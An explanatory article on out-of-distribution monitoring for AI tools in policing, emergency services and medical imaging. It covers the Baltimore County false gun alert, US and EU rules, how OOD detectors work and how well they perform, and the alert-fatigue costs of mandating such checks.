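On October 20, 2025, police in Baltimore County, Maryland, pointed guns at a student who had been eating crisps outside Kenwood High School after football practice. They handcuffed and searched him and found only the crisp bag, The Baltimore Banner reported. An AI weapon detector had wrongly identified him as holding a gun.

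The county's schools use a system called Omnilert, which analyses images from more than 7,000 cameras. When it finds an object that seems to have the features of a firearm, it sends an alert to trained safety staff, who confirm or cancel it. Only a confirmed alert is supposed to go to the police. Other administrators receive the alerts and cancellations too, but just for their information. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives this timeline:

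- 7:04 p.m.: Omnilert sends an alert.
- 7:05 to 7:06 p.m.: Two school safety officials and a police department employee who works with schools review the alert and cancel it.
- 7:17 p.m.: The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct because it is after school hours.
- 7:23 p.m.: The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon.

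The reviewers rejected the alert within two minutes, but the principal passed it on eleven minutes after it was cancelled, and police came to the school. By the time officers set out, the alert had become a report of an armed person, with no indication that it came from a machine or that three people had rejected it. ABC17 News carried the principal's statement that the safety department had reviewed and cancelled the alert. WMAR's *Body cam footage shows officers second guessing AI alert* reports that officers doubted the alert afterwards.

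The state's inspector general for education later found that the system had identified the student's hand movement, not the bag, as a threat. The student had described holding the bag with both hands and one finger out. The inspector general found no bias and called for more training, The Baltimore Banner reported.

OOD monitoring would probably not have prevented this. A teenager with a snack outside a school is an ordinary scene for a school camera. Unless the developers left such scenes out of the training data, the image probably resembled that data and the model misread it. Even if a monitor had flagged the image as unfamiliar, the sensible response would have been human review, and three people did review the image.

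The monitor could have helped only by stopping the alert from reaching the principal. But a weapon detector that suppresses alerts on unfamiliar images could miss a real gun that has an unusual shape or is held in an unusual way. It would be simpler to send alerts only to the reviewers and tell administrators only about those the reviewers confirm. This would have the same benefit without that risk. Baltimore County Public Schools did not announce such a change, but promised to remind staff in annual training that the notices are for awareness. Police said they would remind school officers of the after-hours procedure.

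Missed guns would be a better reason for a monitor than false alarms. If a gun looks unlike those in the training data, Omnilert sends no alert, and nobody knows to review the footage. But a monitor would have to check thousands of cameras for unfamiliar objects all day, and nearly everything it flagged would be harmless.

### Poor photographs in facial recognition

When police try to identify someone from a photo, called the probe image, facial recognition software turns the face into a list of numbers. It then compares this list with those of known people in a database and returns the closest matches as candidates. The numbers are less reliable if the probe image is blurred, dark or taken from above, but the software can still return a full set of candidates.

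An image quality check measures properties such as sharpness, lighting, head angle and the number of pixels between the eyes. It can then reject the photo or warn the officer. In the terms used for X-rays, this is an input quality check rather than OOD monitoring. It doesn't address a major problem, which is that a perfect image of someone who isn't in the database will still produce a list of lookalikes. This is equivalent to a disease missing from the training data. A minimum similarity score can reduce the problem, but some lookalikes will exceed it.

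Image quality checks can't prevent every misuse of face recognition. In 2019 Clare Garvie of Georgetown Law reported that New York police had searched with a blurred image of a man stealing beer and found no useful match. An officer thought the man looked like the actor Woody Harrelson and searched with a photo of Harrelson instead. A quality check might well have rejected the original image, but it would have passed the photo of Harrelson. Only a rule about which photos officers may use could have prevented the second search.

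Interpol, the international police organisation, accepts photos into its facial recognition system only if they meet its quality criteria, and has human examiners check the results. No US federal law sets a minimum quality for the photos that police departments use in facial recognition searches, so each department can decide for itself. Image quality is becoming a more pressing issue as officers start to take the photos on the street. Agents of the US Department of Homeland Security use an app called Mobile Fortify to photograph people and match them against a database, according to FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*.

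### US rules for federal agencies

The main US rules for the government's own AI are in memorandum M-25-21 from the White House budget office, Vought's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). They apply to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on, among other things, people's rights, health and safety, or public safety. Human oversight of the decision does not exempt a system. Agencies must follow seven minimum practices:

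1. test the system before using it
2. assess its likely impact, including whether the data suits the purpose
3. monitor its performance and any harm
4. train the people who operate it
5. provide human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe
6. give people affected by a decision a timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate
7. take feedback from users and the public

The monitoring has to be able to detect "unforeseen circumstances" and changes in the data or in how people use the system. This aim is similar to that of OOD monitoring, but the method described in the memorandum is testing and periodic human review, which would find a pattern of failures rather than warn about one input. The fail-safe is closer to OOD monitoring, because an agency could reasonably decide that a system should withhold its answer on an unfamiliar input, though the memorandum doesn't require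 this.

Agencies had until April 3, 2026 to comply or stop using the system. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice that would increase overall risk or seriously impede critical operations. Small, temporary pilots and national security systems are exempt, and intelligence agencies need not follow the minimum practices.

Compliance was patchy when FedScoop surveyed 28 agencies that April. The Department of Veterans Affairs said it had complied and filled in the required information for 90 high-impact uses. NASA was still developing monitoring protocols for its one high-impact use. The Environmental Protection Agency and the Department of Energy had reclassified some uses as not high-impact, which exempted those uses from the requirements. The departments of Homeland Security, Justice and Commerce had neither replied nor published updated lists. These departments include the federal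 disaster agency, the FBI and the National Weather Service, so the public could not tell whether the agencies most relevant to emergencies and policing had met the deadline.

Even if federal agencies complied fully, the memorandum would not cover most of public safety. It binds only those agencies, and counties and cities run most of the police forces and emergency call centres in the US. It would not have applied to Kenwood High School's use of Omnilert.

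### European rules and professional practice

The EU AI Act reaches local services as well. Its list of high-risk uses includes AI that evaluates and classifies emergency calls, dispatches police, firefighters or ambulances, or sets their priorities, and AI that triages emergency patients. In policing it covers AI that:

- assesses a person's risk of becoming a victim of crime
- works as a lie detector or similar tool
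- evaluates the reliability of evidence
- assesses the risk that someone will offend, where the law allows this
- profiles people during criminal investigations

Remote biometric identification, which includes searching for a face in a crowd, is also on the list. The Act's general duties on resilience and human oversight apply to these uses, but they don't explicitly require a warning when an input is unfamiliar. For remote biometric identification, at least two competent people must also confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although national law can relax this for the police. A second reviewer may catch a false match from a poor photo, but the Baltimore County case shows that a correct review is not enough if the result doesn't reach the people who act.

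The list does not mention weather forecasting or damage mapping, and a camera system that looks for guns rather than identifying people does not clearly fall into any of the policing categories. The Act's high-risk duties may therefore not apply to some of the systems that receive the most unfamiliar inputs.

Professional practice relies on other safeguards. Hurricane forecasters compare models, Interpol screens photos and has people examine the matches, and the authorities in Baltimore County chose more training. Each gives someone a chance to catch an error in a single case, but none requires the software to flag inputs unlike its training data. For hurricanes, comparing models may provide much of the same protection. A warning from the software would add more in an emergency call centre, which seldom has a second, independent system analysing the same call.

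## How well detectors find the inputs on which a model fails

A legal requirement would achieve little if detectors missed the inputs on which models fail. Most of the dozens of published detection methods belong to a few families, which differ in what they measure and what the maker has to supply.

### Detectors that use the model's answer

The simplest detector relies on the model's own confidence. Suppose the chest X-ray tool sorts films into three classes: pneumonia, fluid around the lungs, and neither. For each film x, the tool's last layer produces one number per class, called a logit and written f₁(x), f₂(x) and f₃(x). The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

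p_c(x) = exp(f_c(x)) / Σ_j exp(f_j(x))

The detector flags the film if the highest of these probabilities is too low. The maker has to supply only the probabilities.

The energy score uses the logits before softmax has rescaled them:

E(x) = −log Σ_j exp(f_j(x))

Larger logits give lower energy, which developers treat as a sign that the input is familiar. The model's maker has to expose the logits, because nobody can recover them from the probabilities alone.

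Suppose one film has logits of 4, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 54.6, 2.7 and 1.0, which add up to 58.3. The top probability is 54.6/58.3, or 0.94, and the energy is −log 58.3, or −4.07. A second film has logits of 9, 6 and 5, each five higher. Every exponential is about 148 times as large, but this factor cancels in the softmax, so the top probability is still 0.94. The factor does not cancel in the energy, which falls to −9.07. The two films therefore get the same confidence score, but the first has a higher energy, which marks it as less familiar.

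*Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020) gives a real example. A network had a top probability of 1.00 on a familiar image and 0.99 on a picture of a house number, which was unlike anything in its training data. The energies were −11.19 and −7.11. *ETran* (2023) explains the difference with an identity:

log(top probability) = top logit + E(x)

The log of a model's top softmax probability equals its top logit plus its energy. Familiar inputs tend to have a higher top logit and a lower energy, so the two partly cancel, and the probability loses information that the energy keeps.

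Ordinary training lowers the energy of familiar inputs, according to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*. But it includes no unfamiliar inputs, so it does not necessarily raise their energy. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* (2025) compared the top probability, the top logit and the energy as scores on three networks, and a different score worked best on each. A maker would need examples of unfamiliar inputs to know which score to choose.

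Scores based on a model's confidence fail when the model is confident about something it has never seen. Li and colleagues tested such scores on 14 networks that classify photographs. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar photographs, the detectors missed more than 60% of unfamiliar ones on average. The scores also did badly at telling unfamiliar photographs from familiar ones that showed several objects, with an AUROC of about 60%. A detector could likewise mistake a chest X-ray that shows both pneumonia and fluid for an unfamiliar image.

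### Detectors that measure distance from the training data

The network turns the film into a list of numbers called features, written z, before its last layer assigns a class. A second family of detectors checks whether these features are far from those of the training films.

For the Mahalanobis distance, the maker calculates the average features μ_c of each class, and a covariance matrix Σ that describes how the features vary around those averages. The score is the squared distance to the nearest class average:

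D(x) = min_c (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

The matrix gives more weight to departures in directions where the training films hardly vary. Suppose two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 10. A departure of 10 units adds 100 to the score in the first feature and 1 in the second.

The maker needs access to the network's inner layers and, once, to the labelled training data. The product then has to store only the averages and the matrix, not any patient's film. The method assumes that each class forms a single cloud of points, so it works less well if, for example, pneumonia takes several quite different forms in the training data.

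A nearest-neighbour detector makes no assumption about the shape of the data. It stores the features of the training films, scaled to the same length, and measures the distance from the new film to the k-th closest of them:

r_k(x) = ‖z − z_(k)‖

*Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) notes that modern search software can find an input's nearest neighbors in milliseconds, even among billions of stored images. However, the maker has to ship or host features from its training images, which it may regard as a trade secret.

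Both methods fail if the network's features don't capture what makes the input unfamiliar. To measure how much this matters, Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar photographs, an advantage no real detector has. On a hard set of unfamiliar photographs, its AUROC was more than five points short of perfect, even with features from a very large network trained on internet-scale data. No detector that uses those features can be expected to do better, and the best real detectors did considerably worse.

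### Disagreement among models and reconstruction error

A maker can also train several models on the same data and check whether they agree. Let H be the entropy of a set of probabilities, −Σ p log p, which is higher when the probabilities are more evenly spread. Then

disagreement = H(average prediction) − average of H(each prediction)

Suppose one model puts the chance of pneumonia at 90% and another at 10%. The average prediction is 50%, with an entropy of 0.69. Each model's prediction has an entropy of 0.33, so the disagreement is about 0.37. If both models give 50%, the average is the same but the disagreement is zero, because both rate the film as ambiguous. Disagreement can therefore separate an ambiguous film from one that the training data did not prepare the models to read, which a confidence score cannot do.

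The drawback is that the maker has to train and run several networks. A cheaper version called dropout runs one network repeatedly with random parts switched off. Li and colleagues also point out a problem that gets worse as makers collect more data. With enough familiar examples, the models will agree with one another almost everywhere, including on inputs unlike any of those examples. When the researchers gave a classifier of aeroplanes, dogs and trucks more training data, detection based on this kind of uncertainty got worse. (They estimated the spread of plausible models mathematically instead of training many networks.)

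Reconstruction error, which Dam and colleagues used on the Dutch intensive-care records, needs neither labels nor access to the model. The score is the difference between a new input and the version x̂ that an autoencoder rebuilds:

R(x) = ‖x − x̂‖²

A hospital could build such a check without the maker's help, but it would then compare new patients with the hospital's past patients instead of the model's training data. The method fails when an unfamiliar input is easy to rebuild. For example, a nearly blank film may have a smaller error than an ordinary film with fine detail.

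Other detectors estimate how probable an input is under the training distribution, p(x). Li and colleagues show why this estimate can mislead. Suppose a measurement averages 0 in familiar inputs and 2 in unfamiliar ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in both. A perfect model of the familiar data gives values of 1 and −1 the same score, because they are equally common among familiar inputs. But a value of 1 is equally common in both groups, while a value of −1 is about 55 times as common among familiar inputs as among unfamiliar ones. The detector's maker would need to know what the unfamiliar inputs look like to know that high values are the suspicious ones.

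This also happened with real images. When the researchers deliberately made their statistical model of familiar image features less accurate, it detected unfamiliar images better.

### Conformal p-values and what they guarantee

None of these scores comes with a natural threshold. A conformal p-value supplies one by comparing the new film's score with the scores of n familiar films that the maker has set aside and not used for training:

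p = (1 + number of set-aside films that score at least as high) / (n + 1)

Suppose the maker has set aside 199 films, and three of them score at least as high as the new one. The p-value is 4/200, or 0.02. If the tool flags every film with a p-value of 0.05 or less, it will flag at most 5% of familiar films on average. This limit holds for any of the scores above, however good or bad.

This guarantee requires the new film and the set-aside films to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would not change their joint distribution. *ConfHit* (2026) states this condition in applying the same idea to a different problem. If a hospital's ordinary films differ from the maker's, the condition fails and the false alarm rate can exceed 5%. The maker could set aside films from that hospital instead, but some of those may already be unlike the training data.

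The guarantee also holds only on average over the sets of films the maker might have set aside. An unlucky set could produce too many false alarms for as long as the hospital uses it. In *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) developed stricter p-values that address this problem. They also derived an upper bound on any detector's false alarm rate. The bound holds at every threshold at once, with a chosen level of confidence.

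A regulator could therefore ask makers for a statistical guarantee about false alarms but not about missed cases, because the calculation uses only familiar films. A detector that gave each film a random number would pass the test with a false alarm rate of 5% but catch only 5% of unfamiliar films.

### Results on medical images

Medical AI tools do receive images that are plainly of the wrong kind. *A Comparative Study of Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) notes that pictures of the outside of the eye, and even chest X-rays, can end up in software meant for photographs of the retina.

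Detectors usually catch images that are very different from those a model is meant to read. *A Trustworthy Clinical Decision Support Framework for Brain Tumor MRI Classification* (2026) tested a two-stage detector on 50 brain MRI images and 50 images of other kinds, including photographs and X-rays. The detector was right on 99% of the images, with a false alarm rate of 2%, so it must have caught all 50 of the other images and wrongly flagged one brain MRI image. With so few images, the true miss rate could be as high as about 6%. The test also included no brain CT scans or damaged MRI images, which would have been harder to detect.

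Gutbrod and colleagues built a more demanding benchmark with three tasks: identifying dividing cells in tissue slides, identifying instruments in videos of gallbladder surgery, and detecting Alzheimer's disease on brain MRI. They tested 24 detectors that a maker could add to a finished model. The table shows the AUROC in percent, on which guessing scores 50, for one or more detectors from each family they tested and for two that combine or extend them.

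| Detector | New scanner, tissue slides | Near-OOD, average of three tasks | Far-OOD, tissue slides | Far-OOD, surgery | Far-OOD, brain scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top softmax probability | 53 | 53 | 81 | 33 | 78 |
| Energy | 54 | 49 | 84 | 34 | 70 |
| Dropout | 53 | 53 | 81 | 33 | 77 |
| Nearest neighbours | 58 | 72 | 90 | 38 | 100 |
| Mahalanobis, last feature layer | 59 | 79 | 91 | 51 | 100 |
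| ViM (features and energy) | 60 | 81 | 85 | 55 | 100 |
| Mahalanobis, many layers | 99 | 96 | 100 | 99 | 100 |

Detectors that use the model's answer performed close to chance on near-OOD inputs, which included other types of cancer, other surgical instruments, and brains with strokes or tumours. Distance-based detectors did better but missed many cases. ViM, which adds an energy term to a measure based on features, missed about 49% of near-OOD inputs when its threshold accepted 95% of familiar inputs.

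Performance varied widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. The Mahalanobis detector for the last feature layer had an AUROC of 96% on near-OOD brain scans but 63% on tissue slides. The stroke and tumour scans came from different collections than the Alzheimer's scans, so the detector may have picked up differences other than the disease. Those other differences would not help it detect a rare disease in a patient scanned on a hospital's usual scanner.

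Gutbrod and colleagues warn that the strong results for the detector that uses many layers may mislead. This detector also measures distances in the network's early layers, which respond to colours and edges, features that often change with the scanner. It separated familiar cells almost perfectly from cells of another species imaged on another scanner, but it did much worse when the new cells came from the same species, institution and scanner and differed only in type. As originally designed, it also uses examples of both familiar and OOD images to set the weight of each layer, and a tool's maker may have no examples of a rare disease that will appear in use.

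The surgery videos are an exception to the rule that far-OOD inputs are easy to detect. The foreign images showed bowel polyps and eye operations, and several detectors scored far below 50, meaning they usually rated these images as more familiar than those from the surgery videos. The low scores may be less alarming than they seem, because the model had a "no instrument" class and put many of the polyp images there with high confidence. That answer is correct if the image contains no instrument.

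The model's confidence was more worrying on videos of robotic surgery on pigs, which showed instruments it had not learned. When it labeled something a grasper, its confidence averaged 94% in the pig videos, compared with 79% in familiar videos. No confidence threshold could have caught the errors in the pig videos without also flagging most of the graspers in the familiar ones.

Detectors that do well on everyday photographs often did badly on the medical images tested. On those images, scores based on the model's features tended to work better than scores based on its answer, but on photographs they worked worse. A regulator should therefore not accept a maker's results on a standard photograph benchmark or prescribe one algorithm for every kind of device.

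### Evidence from hospitals

Benchmarks draw familiar and unfamiliar images from separate collections, but in a hospital the two kinds arrive mixed together and unlabelled. Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) come closer to hospital conditions in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*. They installed a monitoring platform in two British NHS trusts and ran two commercial chest X-ray tools on past X-rays to simulate live use. Results took an average of 20 seconds to reach the dashboard.

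The platform's input check used RAD-DINO, a general network for X-rays, to extract features from each film, then reduced these to 27 combined measurements. It measured how far each film was from the average film using Hotelling's T², a squared Mahalanobis distance. At the first trust, the check flagged 78 of 898 films. The researchers attribute 90% of the flags to real problems with image quality, mostly poor positioning, but also implants and other artefacts.

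The share of films flagged is a poor measure of how often unusual films occur. The researchers set the threshold near the 90th percentile of the scores from the same 898 films, so the check was bound to flag somewhat under 10% of them. They also chose the sample partly to ensure it included films with artefacts.

A more basic limitation is that the check compared each film with others from the same hospital rather than with the training data of the two commercial tools. If all of a hospital's films came from a scanner that was absent from a tool's training data, the check would not flag any of them for that reason. The study shows that a hospital can run a check on every film and that the check can find badly taken ones. It did not test whether the tools made more errors on the flagged films, so it does not show that the check can find the films that an AI tool will misread.

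The researchers could not report input results from the second trust because the platform had deleted the data after 30 days. A rule requiring monitoring would also need to make hospitals or vendors keep the records, or nobody could investigate a missed case. Several of the researchers work for Newton's Tree, which makes the platform.

The wider literature has the same gap. In *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026) searched four databases, up to February 2026, for studies of clinical AI after the development stage. They found 1,214 records, and 18 studies met their criteria. Only some followed systems in live use, and most came from rich countries, with an emphasis on radiology. None was a prospective trial that tested whether monitoring improves care. The review left out regulators' databases and vendors' documents, so it may have missed some unpublished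 monitoring.

Most of the monitoring that El Arab and colleagues describe tracks performance, drift and workflow, not single unfamiliar inputs. Some of it, such as the silent trial, would still be useful for testing a detector. In a silent trial, a hospital runs an AI model on current patients but does not show staff the output. A model for a kidney condition in children did markedly worse in its first silent trial than in earlier tests. A detector could be tested the same way at no risk to patients, but El Arab and colleagues cite another 2026 review, by Tikhomirov and colleagues, which found that silent trials vary widely in their terminology and reporting and that no formal guidance exists for them.

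### Whether detection can work in principle

Poor results might only mean that researchers haven't found the right detector yet. But Fang, Li and colleagues used learning theory to prove in 2022 that sometimes no such detector can exist, and they extended that work in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024).

They consider a system h that must classify familiar inputs correctly and recognise OOD ones. If R_in is its average loss on familiar inputs, R_out its average loss on OOD inputs, and α the share of inputs that are OOD, its overall risk is

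R_α(h) = (1 − α) R_in(h) + α R_out(h)

The training data contains only familiar inputs. OOD detection is learnable if, as the training data grows, a single algorithm approaches the lowest possible risk for every combination of familiar and OOD data in a stated collection, not just for one benchmark.

If the collection is unrestricted, no such algorithm exists, because familiar and OOD inputs can overlap. Suppose a certain shadow on a film can come from ordinary pneumonia or from a new disease. The best policy may be to flag the shadow in a hospital where the new disease is common and to accept the shadow where the disease is rare. The training data is the same in both cases, so the algorithm can't determine which policy is better, even with more films of ordinary pneumonia.

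Fang and colleagues prove that detection can be impossible even when familiar and OOD inputs never overlap. For a common type of neural network, detection is learnable in this setting only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images technically meet that condition, but there are so many possible images that the theorem gives a hospital no practical assurance. The researchers also show that detection is learnable for far-OOD images, which differ clearly from familiar ones in both content and style. They conclude that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

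Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) are more optimistic. In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, they prove that detection is learnable if every OOD input lies more than some fixed distance τ from every possible familiar input. They agree that a lack of overlap between OOD and familiar inputs is not enough to make detection learnable, and prove this under an even weaker definition of learnability.

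Their method accepts an input only if the training data rule out its being OOD. Under the distance assumption, it accepts any input within τ of at least one training example and flags the rest, which makes it a nearest-neighbour detector with k = 1. It never misses an OOD input, but it raises many false alarms at first. These become rarer as new training examples fill the gaps between the old ones.

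It may be impossible to say in advance how much data this takes. Garov and Chaudhuri show that a maker can calculate a sufficient number of examples beforehand if the familiar inputs all lie within a region of known maximum size. Without such a limit, the algorithm will eventually have enough data, but nobody can say in advance how much that will be. A regulator that wanted to specify a minimum amount of training data would therefore need to know the limit.

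The result depends on τ. A photograph of a cat is far from any chest X-ray by almost any measure, but an X-ray of a rare lung disease may be closer to one of ordinary pneumonia than some pneumonia X-rays are to each other. The theorems concern the worst case, so they don't prove that detectors will fail on the rare diseases hospitals see, but they do mean that a maker can't establish the detection rate by argument alone and has to test it on the kinds of input that matter.

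Li and colleagues object more specifically to using a model trained only on familiar classes to recognise everything else. They tested one remedy, which is to add a class for "anything else" and train the model on examples of it. They trained a network to distinguish keyboards from porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. The network recognised bottles and cans as foreign, but had trouble with hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines.

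This result is partly encouraging for medicine. Makers of a chest X-ray tool can train a detector on inputs they expect to reach it by mistake, such as children's X-rays or images of the wrong body part, but not on a disease that nobody has described yet.

When Li and colleagues taught a network to be unsure about a wide range of foreign images, its accuracy on altered versions of familiar images fell by more than ten percentage points. For mild changes, such as a noisier image or a different hospital, they would often prefer a model that stays accurate to one that flags the change. A maker that improved its detector in this way could make its tool less accurate on films from a new scanner.

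### Catching errors instead of unfamiliar inputs

The choice of detector also depends on whether a monitor should catch unfamiliar (OOD) inputs or wrong answers. Guérin and colleagues, who argue that it should catch wrong answers, compared six detectors in 54 combinations of network and test data. The detectors ranked differently at finding OOD inputs than at finding errors. The one that caught the largest share of errors draws boxes around the features of the training images and flags anything outside them, but it had no such advantage at finding OOD inputs. A regulator that ranked products by their OOD scores could therefore favour a less safe one.

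They propose improving detectors by leaving out the training images that the network gets wrong, usually only a few, so that the detector does not learn to treat them as safe. This raised the share of errors that the box detector caught from 75% to 77% on average, while the share of its flags that were justified stayed at 68%. The gain is small, but the change takes the maker almost no extra work.

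Pacholec and colleagues describe three measures from Guérin's group for judging a monitor by errors:

- the share of wrong answers that it catches
- the share of wrong answers that still get through
- the share of correct answers that it rejects

The first two always add up to 100%, so a maker needs to report only two numbers. To calculate them, someone has to find the right answer for each case, which takes more work than finding out which scanner or hospital the case came from.

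Unfamiliarity can still help to predict errors. If q is the probability that a film is OOD, the probability that the tool is wrong about it is

P(wrong) = (1 − q) × P(wrong if familiar) + q × P(wrong if OOD)

Suppose q is 30% and the tool would misread 5% of familiar films like this one. If OOD films are those that show a disease missing from the tool's labels, the tool will misread all of them, and the overall risk of a misreading is 33.5%. If they are films from a new scanner, of which the tool misreads 10%, the overall risk is 6.5%. The same OOD score should prompt a warning in the first case and perhaps nothing in the second.

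A well-calibrated confidence score estimates the first term, and the OOD score supplies q. The error rate on OOD inputs is hard to estimate, because a maker can measure it for a known scanner but not for an unknown disease. The maker could assume the worst-case error rate for any very unfamiliar input and accept some needless flags.

Some evidence supports combining scores, but most of it concerns finding OOD inputs rather than model errors. ViM, which adds an energy term to a feature-based measure, had the second-highest near-OOD average in the medical benchmark, behind only the detector whose results may be misleading. On videos with moderate surgical smoke, however, the energy score's AUROC was 24%, and ViM did clearly worse than the feature-based measure alone. Li and colleagues found that adding a confidence score to a Mahalanobis score helped with some networks and datasets, but not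 consistently. Raonić and colleagues' method scores the input and the prediction together, which comes closer to estimating error.

A maker can also keep the checks separate. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) proposes a framework with three kinds of monitor and applies it to software that finds the runway as an aircraft lands. The first monitor checks whether conditions are within the operational design domain, the second looks for OOD inputs inside that domain, and the third looks for signs in the model's internal state or output that it is about to fail on an input that seems familiar. Three of the paper's authors also worked on Guérin's paper.

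For the chest X-ray tool, the first monitor could read the patient's age from the file, the second could examine the image, and the third could check the tool's confidence or compare its answer with a second model's. This arrangement answers much of Guérin's criticism, because the OOD detector only has to catch some of the errors that the other two monitors miss. But each monitor adds false alarms. Dario and colleagues also note that the three fields have developed largely in isolation. Some researchers also want people to take part in the detection. *CHILD* (2026) introduces such a framework for clinics, which needs no extra training of the model.

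### What result would settle the question

A silent trial could show whether detectors are good enough to mandate for a given type of tool. Several hospitals that had not helped develop the detector would run it on all their films, with the threshold fixed in advance. Experts would then establish the right answer for every flagged film, and for a random sample of the others to reveal errors the detector missed.

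The trial would have to be large. If 1% of films are OOD and the tool misreads half of those, 20,000 films would contain about 100 such errors. If the experts found all of them, researchers could estimate, to within about ten percentage points, the share that the detector catches. Separate estimates for new scanners, children and rare diseases would require several times as many films, or a deliberate search for such cases.

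Tests should measure what the detector adds to simpler checks. They would flag one group of cases using the tool's confidence and simple rules about age and scanner, and a second group of the same size using the OOD score as well. If the second group contained clearly more of the tool's serious errors at nearly every hospital, regulators would have good evidence that detectors are accurate enough for a mandate covering that type of tool. If the OOD score added only images of the wrong body part or the wrong kind of scan, regulators should require a check for those images and rely on better testing for other errors. If it added nothing, the performance of today's detectors would not support a mandate.

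## How many alerts a requirement would produce, and what they would cost

Even a detector that did well in such a trial could raise more alerts than a hospital can handle, because nearly every film it screens is familiar.

Suppose a hospital reads 1,000 films a day, 10 of them OOD. If its detector catches 95% of OOD films and has a 5% false alarm rate, on an average day it flags 9.5 of the 10 OOD films and 49.5 of the 990 familiar ones. Staff see 59 alerts, and 16% of them are correct.

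If π is the share of films that are OOD, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate, the share of alerts that are right is

πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

If a monitor flags 95% of OOD films and 5% of all others, half its alerts are right when 5% of films are OOD. If only 1% of films are OOD, wrong alerts outnumber right ones by about five to one.

An alert on a film that really is OOD may still not be useful, because the tool may have read the film correctly. The last column of the table assumes that the tool misreads 30% of OOD films.

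| Situation | OOD films a day | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Alerts a day | Share of alerts that are right | Alerts on OOD films the tool misread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 10 | 95% | 1% | 19 | 49% | 2.9 |
| Ordinary day | 10 | 95% | 5% | 59 | 16% | 2.9 |
| Ordinary day | 10 | 95% | 30% | 307 | 3% | 2.9 |
| Ordinary day, weaker detector | 10 | 51% | 5% | 55 | 9% | 1.5 |
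| After a scanner change | 300 | 95% | 5% | 320 | 89% | 86 |

The first three rows are optimistic, because changing a real detector's threshold to avoid false alarms also makes it miss some OOD films. The weaker detector in the fourth row performs about as well as ViM did on near-OOD medical images.

At the 5% setting, fewer than 3 of the 59 alerts mark an OOD film that the tool misread. If the tool misreads 5% of familiar films, about 2.5 of the 49.5 false alarms will also be on misread films, by chance. A radiologist who rechecks every flagged film will therefore come across about 5 misreadings, while about 47 others that day get no flag. Rechecking 59 films picked at random would turn up about 3. The detector's advantage may be larger than this, since the familiar films it flags are the more unusual ones, which the tool may misread more often.

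A much larger share of alerts is right when OOD films are common. If the hospital replaces a scanner and 300 films a day now come from the new one, there are 320 alerts a day, of which 285 (89%) are right. But all 285 have the same cause. The tool may also read the new films fairly well. If it misreads 10% of them instead of 30%, fewer than 30 of the 320 alerts mark a misread OOD film. One message to the person in charge of the tool, followed by a test on a sample of the new films, would do more good than 285 warnings to radiologists.

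The figures so far are for a single tool. If five tools screen the same film, each with its own detector and a 5% false alarm rate, and their false alarms are independent, 23% of familiar films will set off at least one alert. The false alarms would probably overlap, which would lower that figure. A law that sets a limit for each product does not limit the total number of alerts one radiologist sees.

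### What clinicians do with frequent alerts

Alert fatigue is the tendency to stop paying attention to warnings after seeing many of them. Most of the evidence comes from software that checks prescriptions. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies of warnings about drugs that interact. Clinicians overrode about 80% of these warnings overall, and between 55% and 96% in individual studies. Estimates of how many overrides were inappropriate ranged from 3% to over 90%, so a high override rate can mean that clinicians are dismissing useless warnings or that they are missing dangerous ones. Only five of the studies looked at what happened to patients.

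Sepsis alerts are closer to the worked example, because a predictive model produces them. Wong and colleagues set the second version of the Epic Sepsis Model to catch 60% of cases. Depending on the health system, 13% to 26% of the hospital stays it flagged involved sepsis, which is about as good as the 16% above. But the model rescores every patient every 15 minutes. If each high score is judged by whether sepsis follows in the next four hours, staff would have to evaluate 24 to 69 of them to find one true case. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports 24 false alerts for every true one at three hospitals in the Boston area and calls that level probably unsustainable in routine care. Both studies measure whether alerts were correct, not how often staff overrode them.

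An X-ray tool normally reads each film once, so the figures for whole hospital stays should be a good guide to its OOD alerts. A monitor on a bedside device that takes a new reading every few minutes would have many more chances to raise an alert for the same patient.

The most detailed evidence on why clinicians stop responding to alerts comes from an older study. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, followed 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York from 2010 to 2013. A typical clinician received more than 4,000 reminders a year, such as those for vaccines or cancer screening, and about 1,000 drug alerts. Clinicians accepted roughly a fifth of the reminders and under 1% of the drug alerts.

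Ancker and colleagues found that the chance of a clinician accepting any one reminder fell by 30% for each additional reminder per visit, and by 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient that year. The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference. Responses to six newly launched reminders did not decline steadily, although the researchers cite another study in which responses to alerts about recruiting patients for clinical trials fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. Volume and repetition therefore seem to matter more than how long an alert has been in use.

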